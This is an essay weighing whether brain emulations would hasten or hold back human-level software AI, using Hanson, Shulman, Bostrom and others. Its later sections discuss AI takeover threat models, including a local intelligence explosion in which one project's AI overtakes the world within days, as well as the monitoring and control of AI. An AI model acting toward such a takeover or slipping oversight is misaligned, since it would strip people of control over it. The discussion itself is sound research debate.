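Even a strong acceleration might not lead directly to software that can do nearly every job. Cunningham's team thinks AI may improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, and remain much weaker at messier work. Em researchers could have the same problem. They could test a new training method in an afternoon, but to learn how well the model does a real job, they would have to let it do that job long enough to see what goes wrong.

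Better algorithms for software AI would improve AI assistants but not ems, which favours a longer em era. When AI does the research, a better algorithm gives the company better researchers, or more of them on the same chips, and they go on to find the next algorithm. An em would still be a copy of the same person and cost as much to run as before. So ems would bring one very large jump in research effort, which would then grow only as fast as their economy.

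Emulated researchers would also have AI assistants, which would keep improving. If the assistants were already good enough to sustain an acceleration in research when the first ems appeared, software AI would have come soon anyway, and the ems would only make it arrive sooner. If the assistants were still weak, laboratories would spend most of their money on ems, who could do the work better. Improvements in the assistants would then do little to speed up research until the assistants became good enough, or cheap enough, to replace the ems.

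## Would having brains in software make AI easier to build?

Em researchers would have better material to study, as well as more time. Neuroscientists today can record part of a living brain or map a dead one, but nobody can follow every cell of a human brain while its owner thinks. In an em, researchers could record every signal for as long as they liked. They could silence one region, strengthen one kind of connection, or replace a group of cells with code for what they think those cells compute, and then check whether the em could still follow a conversation. They could give a thousand identical copies the same problem, alter each copy differently, and compare the answers without having to allow for differences in genes or upbringing. If an alteration left a copy unable to speak, they could restore a state saved a minute earlier.

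According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), no other tool combines as much biological realism with as much experimental control as brain emulation. Schons hopes scientists will use emulations to find nature's solutions to computing problems, "so that we might deploy them elsewhere".

Ems would also make experiments much faster by letting brain researchers work at the speed of programmers. Rafal Smigrodzki (2016), in *sciam blog article*, a message to the Extropy mailing list, described spending several years on a failed search for genes that wire part of the brain. He wrote that altering a mouse and reading out the effects takes from six months to a couple of years, while altering a program and seeing the first results can take five minutes. He put the difference in time and cost at about ten thousandfold.

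Some experiments would take longer, because the effects of a change to memory or motivation may show up only after weeks of ordinary life. At 1,000 times human speed, a month takes 44 minutes. If ems can manage only five times human speed, as djbinder estimates in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the same month would take six days.

Hanson accepts that access to ems would help AI researchers, but not enough to double AI's relative pace. He bases this limit only on a comparison with software, not on a measurement.

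### Reading tangled code

Programmers write source code, which has named parts and explanatory comments. The computer runs object code, a long list of elementary instructions with no explanations. Someone who has only the object code can copy it, run it and change any instruction, but may need years to work out what a given section does, especially if the programmers organised it badly. Hanson thinks a brain is like tangled object code, because evolution kept adding to it without reorganising it. Anyone with an em could run it, but that wouldn't help them much in writing a new program.

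In *How Good 99% Brains?*, Hanson warns against judging progress by the share of brain volume that scientists understand. He thinks the volume of a brain part corresponds to the memory and processing that part of a program uses, rather than to its lines of code. The quarter of the brain that is easiest to understand might contain 1 percent of the code or less. Scientists might understand 99 percent of the volume and still be a long way from building anything as useful as a brain.

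Smigrodzki agreed with these premises but not with the conclusion. He thought the tangled parts are mostly old regions such as the midbrain, where genes specify the wiring in detail, and that these regions matter more for running the body than for intelligence. He placed intelligence mainly in the cortex, which seems to use much the same learning procedure throughout. Most of the cortex's complexity would then come from what a person has learned. Smigrodzki compared it to AlphaGo, and expected that program's learning algorithm to be many times shorter than a description of the program after millions of games. Hanson had pointed out that even 100 megabytes of tangled code could take a very long time to work out, but Smigrodzki guessed that the step from chimpanzee to human intelligence might have needed as little as nine kilobytes.

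They argued about it again three months later. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) asked readers to imagine having only the object code for dozens of old financial programs that do similar jobs. He argued that it would be very hard to extract a generic program that could do those jobs too. Smigrodzki objected that brains organise themselves from a small number of principles, while financial programs don't organise themselves. Hanson replied that old statistical programs learn from data and would be just as hard to decipher.

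Smigrodzki's best evidence was that a few hundred electrodes and some software can bypass the cerebellum and the spinal cord and still move a limb. He argued that if such crude equipment can take over whole functions, the brain must divide into fairly separate parts. Hanson replied that one example didn't show brains to be more modular than most software. He also pointed out that programmers have only limited success tidying up old systems, even though they usually have the source code.

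Neither of them knew how many separate tricks a mind needs, and nobody knows now. But ems might make even the most complicated brain regions less of an obstacle. A commenter under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, probably the researcher Steven Byrnes, describes the regions behind human drives as a web of a few thousand peculiar groups of neurons, one of which might track loneliness. Scientists carefully characterise about ten groups a year. At that pace, 3,000 groups would take three centuries, about as long as Hanson expects AI to need in a typical subfield. If experiments on ems made the work a hundred times faster, it would take three years.

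Trained neural networks test the comparison better than anything available in 2016, and each man was partly right. A programmer can write a small language model, including its training procedure, in a few hundred lines of code, while a large trained model may contain hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. So a short learning rule can produce a wide range of abilities, as Smigrodzki expected. Hanson's conclusion that "content matters more than architecture" has also held up well, but it need not mean a long wait for software AI, since training can supply the content.

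Hanson's argument looks stronger on the value of inspection. Engineers can already do to a trained network nearly everything they could do to an em. They can read every signal, change any connection, run identical copies and return to a saved version. Researchers have used this access to work out how some very small networks do arithmetic. In large networks, they have found patterns of activity that go with particular topics, and they can strengthen or weaken these patterns. But they still can't explain most of what a large model does, or write a program by hand that does the same. An em would probably be harder to understand, since engineers at least choose the architecture of an artificial network.

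AI researchers already have complete access to the systems they build, but this doesn't seem to have led quickly to better designs. Most of their progress seems to have come from more computing power, more data, and trying changes to the training method to see which ones work. Ems would probably help in the same way, more through experiments than through attempts to read the code.

### Copying without reading

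Engineers might be able to replace a brain region without understanding it. They could record the signals that enter and leave it, then train a smaller network to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. AI companies already do something similar, called distillation, when they train a small model to imitate a large one. Hanson's comparison with object code leaves out this possibility.

Djbinder thinks distilling an em could be fairly fast and cheap if the brain divides neatly into regions whose signals engineers can use as training data. If they had to train on the em's outward behaviour alone, they would get far less information per hour, and the cost would rise accordingly. Djbinder guesses that a distilled network could capture what a person does in the next few seconds, but is much less confident that it could capture how her beliefs and memories change over months. To teach a network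 those changes, engineers might have to run the em through years of life to produce examples. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would live through ten years in under four days.

Distillation could greatly reduce the computing an emulation needs. Djbinder estimates that a detailed emulation would take between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 calculations a second, while Joseph Carlsmith estimates that matching what the brain does would take about 10^15. If both estimates are right, a perfect distillation would need 300 to 1,000 times less computing than the detailed emulation, though nobody knows how close engineers could get.

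### Help before the first em

Hanson's limit of a factor of two applies after ems exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects brain research to help AI before then. In The Conversation, he predicts that work towards emulation would first produce a "distorted human-ish mind" rather than a faithful copy. He thinks the work would probably lead to neuromorphic AI even earlier. This kind of AI borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any one brain. AI already uses neural networks and learning from rewards, and Bostrom suggests that a few more basic principles might be enough.

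How much work on ems would help people build AI depends on what the makers of ems have to understand. Hanson told Horgan that they would need to understand only each type of cell. According to *Superintelligence 18*, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap takes a similar view, while Ken Hayworth has described an emulation that would draw heavily on an advanced understanding of human thought.

Even Hanson's minimum would give AI researchers a working set of learning rules. An em that can learn a trade needs rules for how each kind of connection changes with experience, and its makers would have to write those rules or fit them to data. The em's wiring might be as hard to read as object code, but its makers could still apply the same rules to a new network and see whether it learned better than existing AI.

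Having brains in software might not make AI easier to build. Evolution adapted the brain's learning rules and its initial wiring to each other, so the rules could be useless without some of the tangled parts. Researchers could also know what each cell does without knowing what the whole brain computes. The commenter, probably Byrnes, compares cell-by-cell emulation to simulating every transistor in a chip, and says that even the fastest modern computer can't run *Pong*, a game from 1972, that way in real time. He concludes that emulation without understanding is impractical. If he is right, scientists will have to learn how the cortex works before they can build an em, and could use that knowledge to build software AI first.

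*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* gives a version of Bostrom's argument that doesn't depend on finding a few deep principles. Anyone who can emulate a whole brain could have emulated part of one earlier, perhaps a patch of cortex or a single neuron modelled accurately over a long period. AI companies are good at finding uses for such parts, and they wouldn't need the result to resemble a person. The post mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist wants to collect brain data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm".

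So far, though, AI has taken little from neuroscience. The post concedes this and attributes it to the slow progress of neuroscience. Djbinder estimates that spending $100 million on emulation now would bring AI forward by only about a day. At that rate, $10 billion would bring it forward by just over three months. AI researchers have long disagreed about whether emulation would help. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller that asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. Among participants at artificial general intelligence conferences, 46 percent included whole brain emulation, but none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers did.

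Djbinder's estimate assumes that AI is advancing quickly without help from brains, but in that case ems probably wouldn't come first. If ems came first because software AI had stalled, it probably couldn't do something that brains can, such as learn a job from a few examples. Brain research would then be worth much more than a day of progress. If a ban had held AI back, ideas from brain research might accumulate without anyone being allowed to use them.

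Spillover before the first em would leave less progress for AI to make once the em era began. Suppose it supplied half of what Hanson thinks would remain, leaving five doublings instead of ten. If access to ems then doubled the pace of AI progress, the most Hanson considers, software AI would arrive two and a half months into the em era, which the typical em would experience as about 210 years.

### Small changes to a copied mind

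Ems themselves might also change gradually until they are no longer recognisably human. Hanson assumes that engineers will have found about 1,000 useful adjustments by the time competition has pushed wages down close to the cost of hardware. Some would probably resemble drugs. Djbinder notes that antidepressants change how people process emotion, and that a small variation in a single gene measurably affects how people think. In an em, engineers could make such a change in only one type of brain cell.

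A bolder company might change the size of whole regions. Removing tissue is easier than adding it. People who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can sometimes still think and speak, so an em might also manage without some regions. Added cells would be useless until the em had learned to use them, and engineers might have to wait subjective years to find out whether the enlargement had worked.

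Engineers could also improve ems by selection, altering many copies more or less at random, giving them difficult tasks, keeping the best and repeating. Evolution improved brains this way, so engineers wouldn't need to understand the brain's tangled code. If each round took a subjective year, ems running at 1,000 times human speed could complete about 830 rounds in Hanson's ten months, roughly twice the number of human generations since farming began. At five times human speed, they could complete only four. Most random changes to a brain make it worse, so the process would produce many damaged ems for every improved one.

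A reader of Overcoming Bias points out that any company would prefer an em that does the same work with 10 percent less processing power, since it would cost less to run. If these improved ems paid 5 percent of their wages to the researchers who altered them, the researchers would collect 5 percent of an entire industry's wages until someone else produced a better em. In an industry with a million ems earning $50 an hour around the clock, that would be $60 million a day.

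Such savings would also compound. Seven cuts of 10 percent would more than halve the cost of running an em, and 22 would reduce it to about a tenth. Reducing it to less than a thousandth would take 66 cuts, so only 66 of Hanson's 1,000 adjustments would have to save 10 percent each. In practice, many adjustments would interfere with one another, and later savings would be harder to find.

Hanson thinks companies would do better to repair and repurpose the mind's existing parts than to remove them, because those parts helped our ancestors compete. Workers who take breaks get more done, people whose minds wander notice problems nobody asked about, and love and sex help people form useful relationships. This suggests that many careless cuts would fail. But a company could run a thousand trimmed copies beside the original for a subjective year and keep only those that worked just as well. An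 em that checks tax forms all day might do well without romance, and Alexander's economy without persons could begin with cuts like that.

### When does an em become software AI?

Once engineers start altering ems, having wiring copied from a particular person is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mind to behave like her.

If the makers of a programmer's em improved her concentration, her friends would still recognise her and nobody would call her software AI. After 30 more changes, she might be unable to see, remember nothing of her childhood and have no interest in anything except code. Her friends would no longer recognise her, but she would still run on wiring copied from the programmer's brain, and her makers could not have built her from scratch.

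A distilled copy is the reverse. Engineers train a network to imitate the programmer at work, and her colleagues can't tell the two apart over an afternoon, but the network contains none of her wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues would call it a simulation rather than an emulation. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Schons similarly says that "in a sense, large language models are brain simulators".

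Many of the first ems might be somewhere in between. If their makers didn't know how certain cells learn, they could fill the gaps with machine learning. The result might behave like a particular person for half a minute, then grow stranger as its artificial learning rules took it further from the original.

The more useful test here seems to be whether a mind's wiring was copied from a brain, because this separates minds people have learned to build from minds they have only copied and cut down. By this test, the trimmed programmer is still an em, but the distilled one is software AI.

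The choice of test greatly affects the forecast. Suppose engineers learned to distil ems two months after ems had taken over most work, and the distilled copies soon replaced the originals. By the wiring test, human-level software AI would have arrived after two doublings instead of the ten Hanson forecasts, although nobody understood intelligence much better than before. Judged by behaviour, the workers would still be ems, and Hanson's forecast could still come true. But if an em had to pass both tests, heavy trimming might end the era even before distillation did.

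Under the wiring test, the era might never begin. By djbinder's figures, ems would have to become hundreds of times cheaper to compete with human workers, and distillation might provide most of that saving. The first copies cheap enough to take over the world's work could therefore be distilled ones, and by that test humans would then lose their jobs directly to software AI. Hanson might still reasonably call this the age of em, because most of his predictions about careers, friendship and retirement depend on workers having human habits and would hold with or without copied wiring.

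## Would emulations want to build software AI, and could they hold it back?

Even if ems could build human-level software AI, they would need a reason to. Today a program that takes over a person's job saves the employer a salary. An em already works for little more than the cost of the computer it runs on, so a program that needed the same computer would save almost nothing.

### What would an employer save?

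Suppose the hardware for one human-speed em rents for $1 an hour. By Hanson's factor-of-four estimate, an em would then earn between $1 and $4 an hour. The table compares software with ems at both ends of that range, and with a human who earns $50. All the prices are invented.

| Hardware the software needs | Its cost per hour | Saving over a human at $50 | Saving over an em at $4 | Saving over an em at $1 |
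|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice an em's | $2.00 | $48.00 | $2.00 | Loses $1.00 |
| The same as an em's | $1.00 | $49.00 | $3.00 | Nothing |
| Half an em's | $0.50 | $49.50 | $3.50 | $0.50 |
| A tenth of an em's | $0.10 | $49.90 | $3.90 | $0.90 |

Software's hardware needs hardly matter when it competes with a human, but they determine whether anyone would buy it instead of hiring an em at $1. The savings from replacing an em at $4 with software probably wouldn't last, because ems who feared replacement could accept pay as low as $1.

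Ems would also match some of the usual advantages of machines, such as avoiding fatigue. Hanson expects most em work to be done by "spurs", copies that start the workday rested and retire or end when it is over. Shulman suggests saving an em's state at its most productive moment and starting a fresh copy for every short task, which he thinks might raise output severalfold.

The saving per job is small, but there would be many jobs. If ten billion ems worked at $1 an hour, software that needed half the hardware would save $120 billion a day. A team of a million researchers at 1,000 times human speed would cost $24 billion a day. If they needed eight weeks, as the square-root rule implies, the work would cost about $1.3 trillion, which the savings would cover in eleven days.

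Whoever paid for the research would collect only part of those savings. With a 5 percent share, they would need more than seven months to recover the money. The market would double every month, but investors could also double their money every month elsewhere, so the two effects roughly cancel. Seven months is a large part of an era that Hanson expects to last only a year or two, and rivals running at typical em speed would have about 600 subjective years in that time to copy the invention.

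Cheap labour makes research cheaper too. Replacing a human saves $49 an hour, about the cost of an hour of a human researcher's time, while replacing an em saves 50 cents, half the cost of an em researcher's hour. So the saving falls by 99 percent in dollars but only by about half relative to researchers' pay. Experiments don't become cheaper in the same way, because they run on the same hardware as ems. If software AI depends mostly on large experiments, the motive per job is about a hundred times weaker.

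Em programmers would have another reason to work on efficient software. Hanson expects low wages to push software engineers towards performance and away from abstraction, the general-purpose design that saves programmers' time but often wastes computing time. Because labour would be cheap relative to hardware, it would be worth spending thousands of hours making a program run on less hardware. Software AI needs this kind of improvement to compete with ems.

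Hanson told Gizmodo that an em economy would be much more competitive than ours, because small gains in efficiency would lead to bigger displacements. A company whose costs were mostly labour could not ignore a 10 percent saving for long if its rivals were already making it. The weak incentive to automate each job might therefore delay the first sale of software AI more than it would slow its spread.

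### Who would gain and who would lose?

People who own computers would gain most from software AI. Shulman describes employers copying ems until hardware rents have risen and wages have fallen to the same level. Ems could then earn most of the world's income as wages and pay nearly all of it to the owners of the hardware they run on. If software did the same work on half the hardware, each computer could do twice as much, and its owner would profit unless the price of that work also fell by half.

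At first, many of these owners would be human. In his 2016 review for Econlib, Caplan calls humans in the em world "true rentiers", who hold most of the wealth and contribute nothing. He fears for their safety, because even a small risk of conflict in each em generation adds up over many generations. Ems running at 1,000 times human speed would go through about 1,000 generations in one human generation. If each carried a one in 1,000 risk of war with humans, the chance of at least one war would be 63 percent. But if the em era lasted one year, it would contain only about 33 generations, and the chance would be about 3 percent. Owners who shared Caplan's fear might want to replace ems with software, if they trusted the software more.

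Workers would be more divided. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. One clan might supply most of the world's tax accountants, and would lose most of its work if software could do tax accounts. Hanson expects software to take over one kind of task after another, so the other clans would at first keep their jobs and get cheaper accounts. They would have little reason to defend the accountants, and might have no allies when software took over their own work. A clan could protect itself by investing in the companies that were replacing it. Hanson expects the members of a clan to manage their money together, so larger clans could do this easily.

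An individual em has more to fear from unemployment than a human does. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson thinks an em that could no longer earn its subsistence would "die" by erasure, whether or not it agreed. But if investments doubled every month, savings of about $1,050 would bring in $1 an hour, enough to run an em at human speed for as long as the growth lasted. An em running at 1,000 times human speed and earning twice its costs could save that much in just over an hour, which it would experience as about six weeks. Ems that only covered their costs couldn't save, and short-lived copies might own nothing.

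Retired ems would have a different reason to oppose software AI. Retiring to a slow speed would be cheap, but Hanson says retirees would live only as long as em civilisation stayed stable, so a second upheaval might kill them. They could have little say, because he thinks ems might weight votes by speed. A retiree running at a thousandth of human speed would then have a millionth of a typical em's vote.

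Some working ems might resist software AI for reasons other than money. In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, Hanson imagines an older Microsoft engineer in 1990 who wants to influence the software of 2016. She should hope that Microsoft's systems stay dominant, because engineers who switch to another framework will replace more of her work. Hanson expects most ems to be subjectively 50 or older, so they would often be in her position, having spent their lives on institutions and skills designed for human minds, which software AI might not need. But a few young clans with little to preserve could be enough to build it.

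### Copies that share their values

Anyone who wanted to stop those few would need people willing to enforce the ban. Shulman argued in 2010 that copies could act together far more closely than humans can. A government could examine one em exhaustively with psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of its software. Once the government was satisfied that the em was loyal, it could fill an entire police force with copies of that em. Experience might gradually change the copies' values, so each would work for a short time and then accept deletion, and a fresh copy of the same saved state would replace it.

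Shulman calls a group of related ems a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Ems may be willing to do this because many people who think about personal identity care more about whether someone with their memories and plans continues than about which body or computer that person occupies. A soldier willing to die for her country, he suggests, might do it a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life. Competition would favour ems like her. When wages barely cover hardware, even a modest advantage in productivity lets one group of ems undercut another until it can no longer pay for its hardware.

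Superorganisms would make it easier to restrain AI research within a country. Shulman imagines as many as one loyal monitor for each of the other residents. These monitors could enforce a ban on dangerous experiments or protect a liberal constitution, but they could also keep a dictatorship in power forever.

Between countries, the effect depends on whether they can inspect each other. Suppose one government's officials are all copies of one em, and its rival's are all copies of another. Shulman proposes joint inspection teams with members from both lineages. Both sides could check the program that protected the team from tampering. The inspectors could send only short, public messages and would regularly be reset to a saved state, so they couldn't take military secrets home. Human arms inspectors can't forget what they have seen, which is one reason governments hesitate to let them in. Hanson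 describes a similar idea on a smaller scale, with police spurs that search private records and report only the crimes they find.

Without a treaty, the same loyalty would make rivalry more dangerous. In Shulman's example, a surprise attack would destroy an enemy country, but retaliation would destroy 90 percent of the attacker's own inhabitants. People who value their own lives would be appalled, but members of a superorganism already accept deletion as routine and could replace the losses once they had built new hardware. A country with such a neighbour would badly want better weapons, and perhaps software AI to design them. A secret laboratory could also employ a thousand copies of one loyal person and expect none of them to reveal its work.

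In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that shared values would extend very far, because values tend to match closely in a single brain or a small team but much less so in a nation. An organisation that keeps its copies identical by returning to one saved mind also loses much of what its workers discover, since two copies that have learned different jobs can't easily combine what they know. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits at lower cost, especially as ems could agree to the terms of a copy's life before making it.

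This is a good argument against expecting the whole em world to become one superorganism, but Shulman's inspection scheme doesn't require that. A few lineages of loyal inspectors might be enough, while everyone else traded and specialised as Hanson describes. In a January 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied his argument to every kind of copyable intelligent program. So if software AIs were built, they might be able to act together as well as ems can, and ems would then lose one of their main advantages over them.

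### Could anyone enforce a worldwide limit?

Hanson concedes that strong global coordination could limit the copying of ems, but he says it would need strong surveillance, which is "hard to manage". Limits on AI research would need at least as much surveillance, because an AI program is easier to hide than a population of ems. He also expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate politics in many cities and firms, so a ban might end when the coalition that passed it loses power.

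If economies grew rapidly, a country that restrained itself while its rivals did not would quickly fall behind. Suppose two countries started equal and one doubled its economy every month. If a ban reduced the other's growth rate by a tenth, the unrestrained economy would be twice as large after ten months. If the ban halved the growth rate, it would be 32 times as large. Shulman expects competitive pressure to make countries abandon rules that hold back productive ems, and rules against productive software would face the same pressure.

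Yet countries that compete often regulate alike. In *The World Forager Elite*, Hanson asks how regulation could have stifled a technology such as nuclear power in so many countries at once. Major powers may have pressured the others because nuclear power is so close to nuclear weapons, but he also finds a strong correlation between countries in many other kinds of regulation, where that explanation doesn't work. If the leaders of em cities came from a thousand clans who all knew one another, they might agree even more easily than today's governments do.

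Even a well-enforced ban might only delay software AI. By the earlier estimate, software AI would take nine to 18 months to develop if one in 10,000 units of em labour went into the research, and 19 to 28 months if a ban cut that to one in ten million. Eliminating 99.9 percent of the research would therefore delay software AI by only about ten months, because the economy would grow a thousandfold in that time and the illegal research would grow with it. To stop the research from growing, the authorities would have to halve its share of em labour every month. In a population of ten billion ems, one in ten million is only 1,000, and they would be hard to find.

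Large experiments use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat, so they would be easier to find than researchers. A ban would therefore work best if software AI still needed huge training runs. Even a ten-month delay would matter a great deal to typical ems, who would experience it as another 830 years.

### Two dangerous transitions instead of one

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk about joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon calls emulation "not a stable state". She expects it to lead either to AGI or to a lasting end to research. Bostrom argues in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014) that, unless research stops, a world that builds ems first has to survive two great changes, the arrival of ems and later that of software AI. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, which draws on that chapter, concludes that the total risk could be higher if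 emulation comes first.

The total risk could also be lower if ems made the later change to software AI safer. Suppose that going straight to software AI carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and the change to ems carries 5 percent. The longer route is safer if the risk from the later change is below about 16 percent. If the change to ems carries 15 percent, the later risk has to be below about 6 percent. These percentages are invented, but they show that the advantage of the longer route depends heavily on the change to ems being fairly safe.

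Bostrom sees several reasons why software AI might be less dangerous if ems already existed, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the chapter. He expects a less explosive change because ems would already be numerous and fast. Controlling an AI would probably also be easier for minds closer to it in ability. If ems were cleverer than humans, they might handle the problem better, and the first group to develop ems might have enough of a lead to build AI without much interference.

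Salamon uses the atomic bomb to illustrate how such a lead might help. The United States built one four years before any other country. If the leading group in an AI race had a similar lead and ran its ems at 1,000 times human speed, the ems would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety. She adds that faster computers would speed up the ems as well as the AI programs they were testing, making those programs easier to monitor.

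A four-year lead is hard to imagine in Hanson's scenario, since the em economy would double 48 times in four years. A one-month lead is more plausible and would still give the leaders 83 subjective years. But the researchers trying to make AI more powerful would get the same extra time as those trying to make it safe. If ems could run at only five times human speed, as djbinder estimates, even a four-year lead would give them just 20 subjective years. Faster computers would speed up both ems and AI, but better algorithms would speed up only the AI.

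People might also be in a worse position at the start of the second transition than at the start of the first. *Superintelligence 27* raises the objection that ems might not inherit human values, because an em accurate enough to do a job might not be accurate enough to keep the original person's motives. Even if it did keep them, human motives aren't always good. If emulation produced a slower change than software AI would, people would have more time to respond, but power would be more likely to be divided among rivals, which Bostrom considers dangerous. *Superintelligence 27* also raises doubts about whether the change would be slower.

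Bostrom concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that its overall effect on risk is unclear once the second transition, to software AI, is included. He thinks the case for promoting emulation is stronger for someone who doubts that humans could control software AI and who worries less about a second transition, brain-inspired AI, and a world divided among rivals.

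The hope that ems would handle software AI well also depends on their still having recognisably human values when it arrived. Shulman warns that competition could force ems to adopt alterations that made them more productive but risked insanity or changed values. He suggests selecting and testing the first ems for benevolence, so that kind ems could shape what followed. They would have to act before competition became fierce, because once wages had fallen to the cost of hardware, a kinder em that cost 5 percent more to run would be out of work.

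## What would the next era be like, and could something else begin it?

If human-level software AI arrived today, its biggest economic effect would be that factories could produce workers. Ems would have the same effect, so whichever came second would change the economy less. In his *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, Anders Sandberg calls copyable human or machine capital "economic plutonium" and expects radical growth from it, whether it takes the form of ems or AI.

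### What could software AI add?

Software AI could make minds cheaper. Suppose half of the em economy's capital is the computers that run ems and the equipment that powers and cools them, and the other half is mines, factories and everything else. If minds became free, the economy could put all its capital into the other half and grow about twice as fast, doubling every two weeks instead of every month. If minds took up 90 percent of capital, it would double every three days. Even the smallest jump in Hanson's range, 64-fold, would require minds to take up more than 98 percent of capital. That is hard to believe, because construction and machinery alone make up over a third of output in the fastest-growing economy that *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes.

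Redesigned minds might do more to begin a new era than cheaper ones. Hanson thinks a new era needs innovations to spread faster. Ems who have learned different trades can't easily combine what they know, but engineers might build software minds that can, which would bring that faster spread closer.

Ems would have some advantages of their own. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that effective groups rely on hierarchy, specialisation and structured disagreement, while today's reasoning models produce a single conversation. An em company could organise itself this way from the start because its workers would be copies of people who already knew how.

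Software AI could also improve the researchers who improve it, which ems mostly can't do. This seems the most likely route to a large jump in growth, but an economy that doubled in hours would also need machinery that could copy itself in hours. Some bacteria copy themselves in about 20 minutes, so it is physically possible. But they only have to turn warm broth into more bacteria, and nobody has built a factory that can copy itself nearly that fast.

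Caplan expects emulated minds and software AI to differ little. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he argues that employers would choose robot-like people to copy. If so, software AI would replace workers who already resembled it.

Software AI could therefore take every em's job without starting a new era. The ems would see this as the end of their world, but an economist looking only at growth might see nothing unusual.

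### A slow handover or a sudden takeover?

Hanson expects a slow handover within firms, markets and laws that ems had built. He thinks the most entrenched features of human minds would last longest. These support social life, serve as shared standards, or are common to most mammals. For example, a program that negotiated with ems would have to understand promises and reputations as long as ems still cared about them.

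This account relies on his view that innovation consists mostly of small steps. In the interview that AI Impacts summarised, he adds that academic progress, measured by citations, isn't concentrated in a few big advances in any field. If AI progress is similar, no single advance would put its makers far ahead of the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom think the next era might begin with a local intelligence explosion, in which one project's AI improves itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says AI is more likely to go from human level to far beyond it within minutes, days or at most a few years than over decades. As Hanson reads him, Bostrom also thinks that such an explosion in software would give one project control of the world even if the earlier arrival of ems had not.

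*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces Hanson's description of an intelligence explosion, in which a small team finds a powerful new design for an AI. The improved AI helps the team find several related improvements. Together they become better than the rest of the world combined at innovating or stealing, and they take over within days or months.

For this to happen, such a design must exist, and one team must find it first and keep it secret for long enough. According to Hanson, people who expect this to happen note that humans can do many kinds of mental task and outcompeted other primates. They add that people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, which might mean that there is a general ability to improve. They also see human biases as a sign that evolution left plenty of room for better minds.

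Yudkowsky sets a high standard for such a design. In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools improve one another until it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of success. Yudkowsky answered that it would have to be doing something on the same order as the invention of animal or human brains. They disagree partly about whether an advance of that size remains to be found.

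In his book, Hanson writes that the scenario "looks suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot", in which a lone genius builds a genius machine in a secret laboratory. Alexander replies that without the words "genius" and "villain", the story is about a group, perhaps at Google or a university, building an AI that can edit its own code. He finds that no stranger than most of civilisation changing from humans to ems within a year or two. Alexander is right that the comparison with comic books proves nothing, and Hanson is badly placed to make it because his own forecast includes millimetre-tall workers.

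But Hanson also gives 15 reasons, several of which rest on his view that content matters more than architecture. In 60 years of AI research, he writes, architecture has made only a modest difference to how well systems work. Other reasons concern human evolution. He thinks our brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, and that we outcompeted them mainly by sharing culture. If so, human success isn't evidence that a small improvement in a single mind brings enormous power.

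Muehlhauser calls Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the local explosion, but agreed with a reader who complained that the studies Hanson cites support his claims less strongly than the book suggests. One of the 15 reasons also looks weak now. Hanson wrote in 2016 that proposals for new AI architectures were increasingly rare, and a year later researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the architecture behind most of today's language models. But Google published the design and its rivals built on it, which supports Hanson's view on secrecy.

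Hanson's best objection is that one small project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined, including others trying to improve AI. Suppose a project starts with a millionth of the world's resources and has to match the rest of the world within a month. Today's economy barely grows in a month, so the project would have to double its resources 20 times, growing about 3,600 times as fast as everyone else. In an em economy that doubled during the month, the project would need 21 doublings but would have to grow only 21 times as fast as everyone else.

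By this measure, a local explosion needs a much smaller relative advantage in an em world. But the project's rivals would also think faster. During that month, typical ems would have 83 subjective years to notice what was happening, copy the design or attack the laboratory. An AI that could steal resources wouldn't need to build everything itself, but its targets would have had subjective decades to improve their security.

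J. Storrs Hall, who writes about AI, suggests in a comment on Muehlhauser's post that there could be an explosion without a single winner. Hall had predicted that once AI started to work, money and talent would pour into the field, as they did into aviation after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in Paris. Better results would attract more investment, which would produce better results across the whole field. Software AI could therefore arrive quickly and still belong to many competing companies.

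### An economy without people

Alexander has a different worry, one that needs no villain or single winner. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers drive their children to football. The company then replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software, and each change raises profits. Eventually the shareholders are investment programs, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could go on building mines and factories without benefiting anybody. Alexander calls this the Ascended Economy, an idea he took from his reading of the philosopher Nick Land.

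He places ems partway along this path, since they keep human minds but lose their bodies and perhaps their leisure. He thinks Hanson makes the future too human, and compares the book to *Star Wars*, in which people who can cross the galaxy still use human pilots because audiences like stories about humans.

In a follow-up post, *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander considers how production could lose its connection with people. A company that makes mining robots from steel could trade with one that uses mining robots to get steel, and the two could keep each other going forever. But he doubts that anyone would set this up on purpose. The first companies have to sell to humans, later ones sell to those companies, and humans ultimately own the shares, so the whole chain should still exist to serve people.

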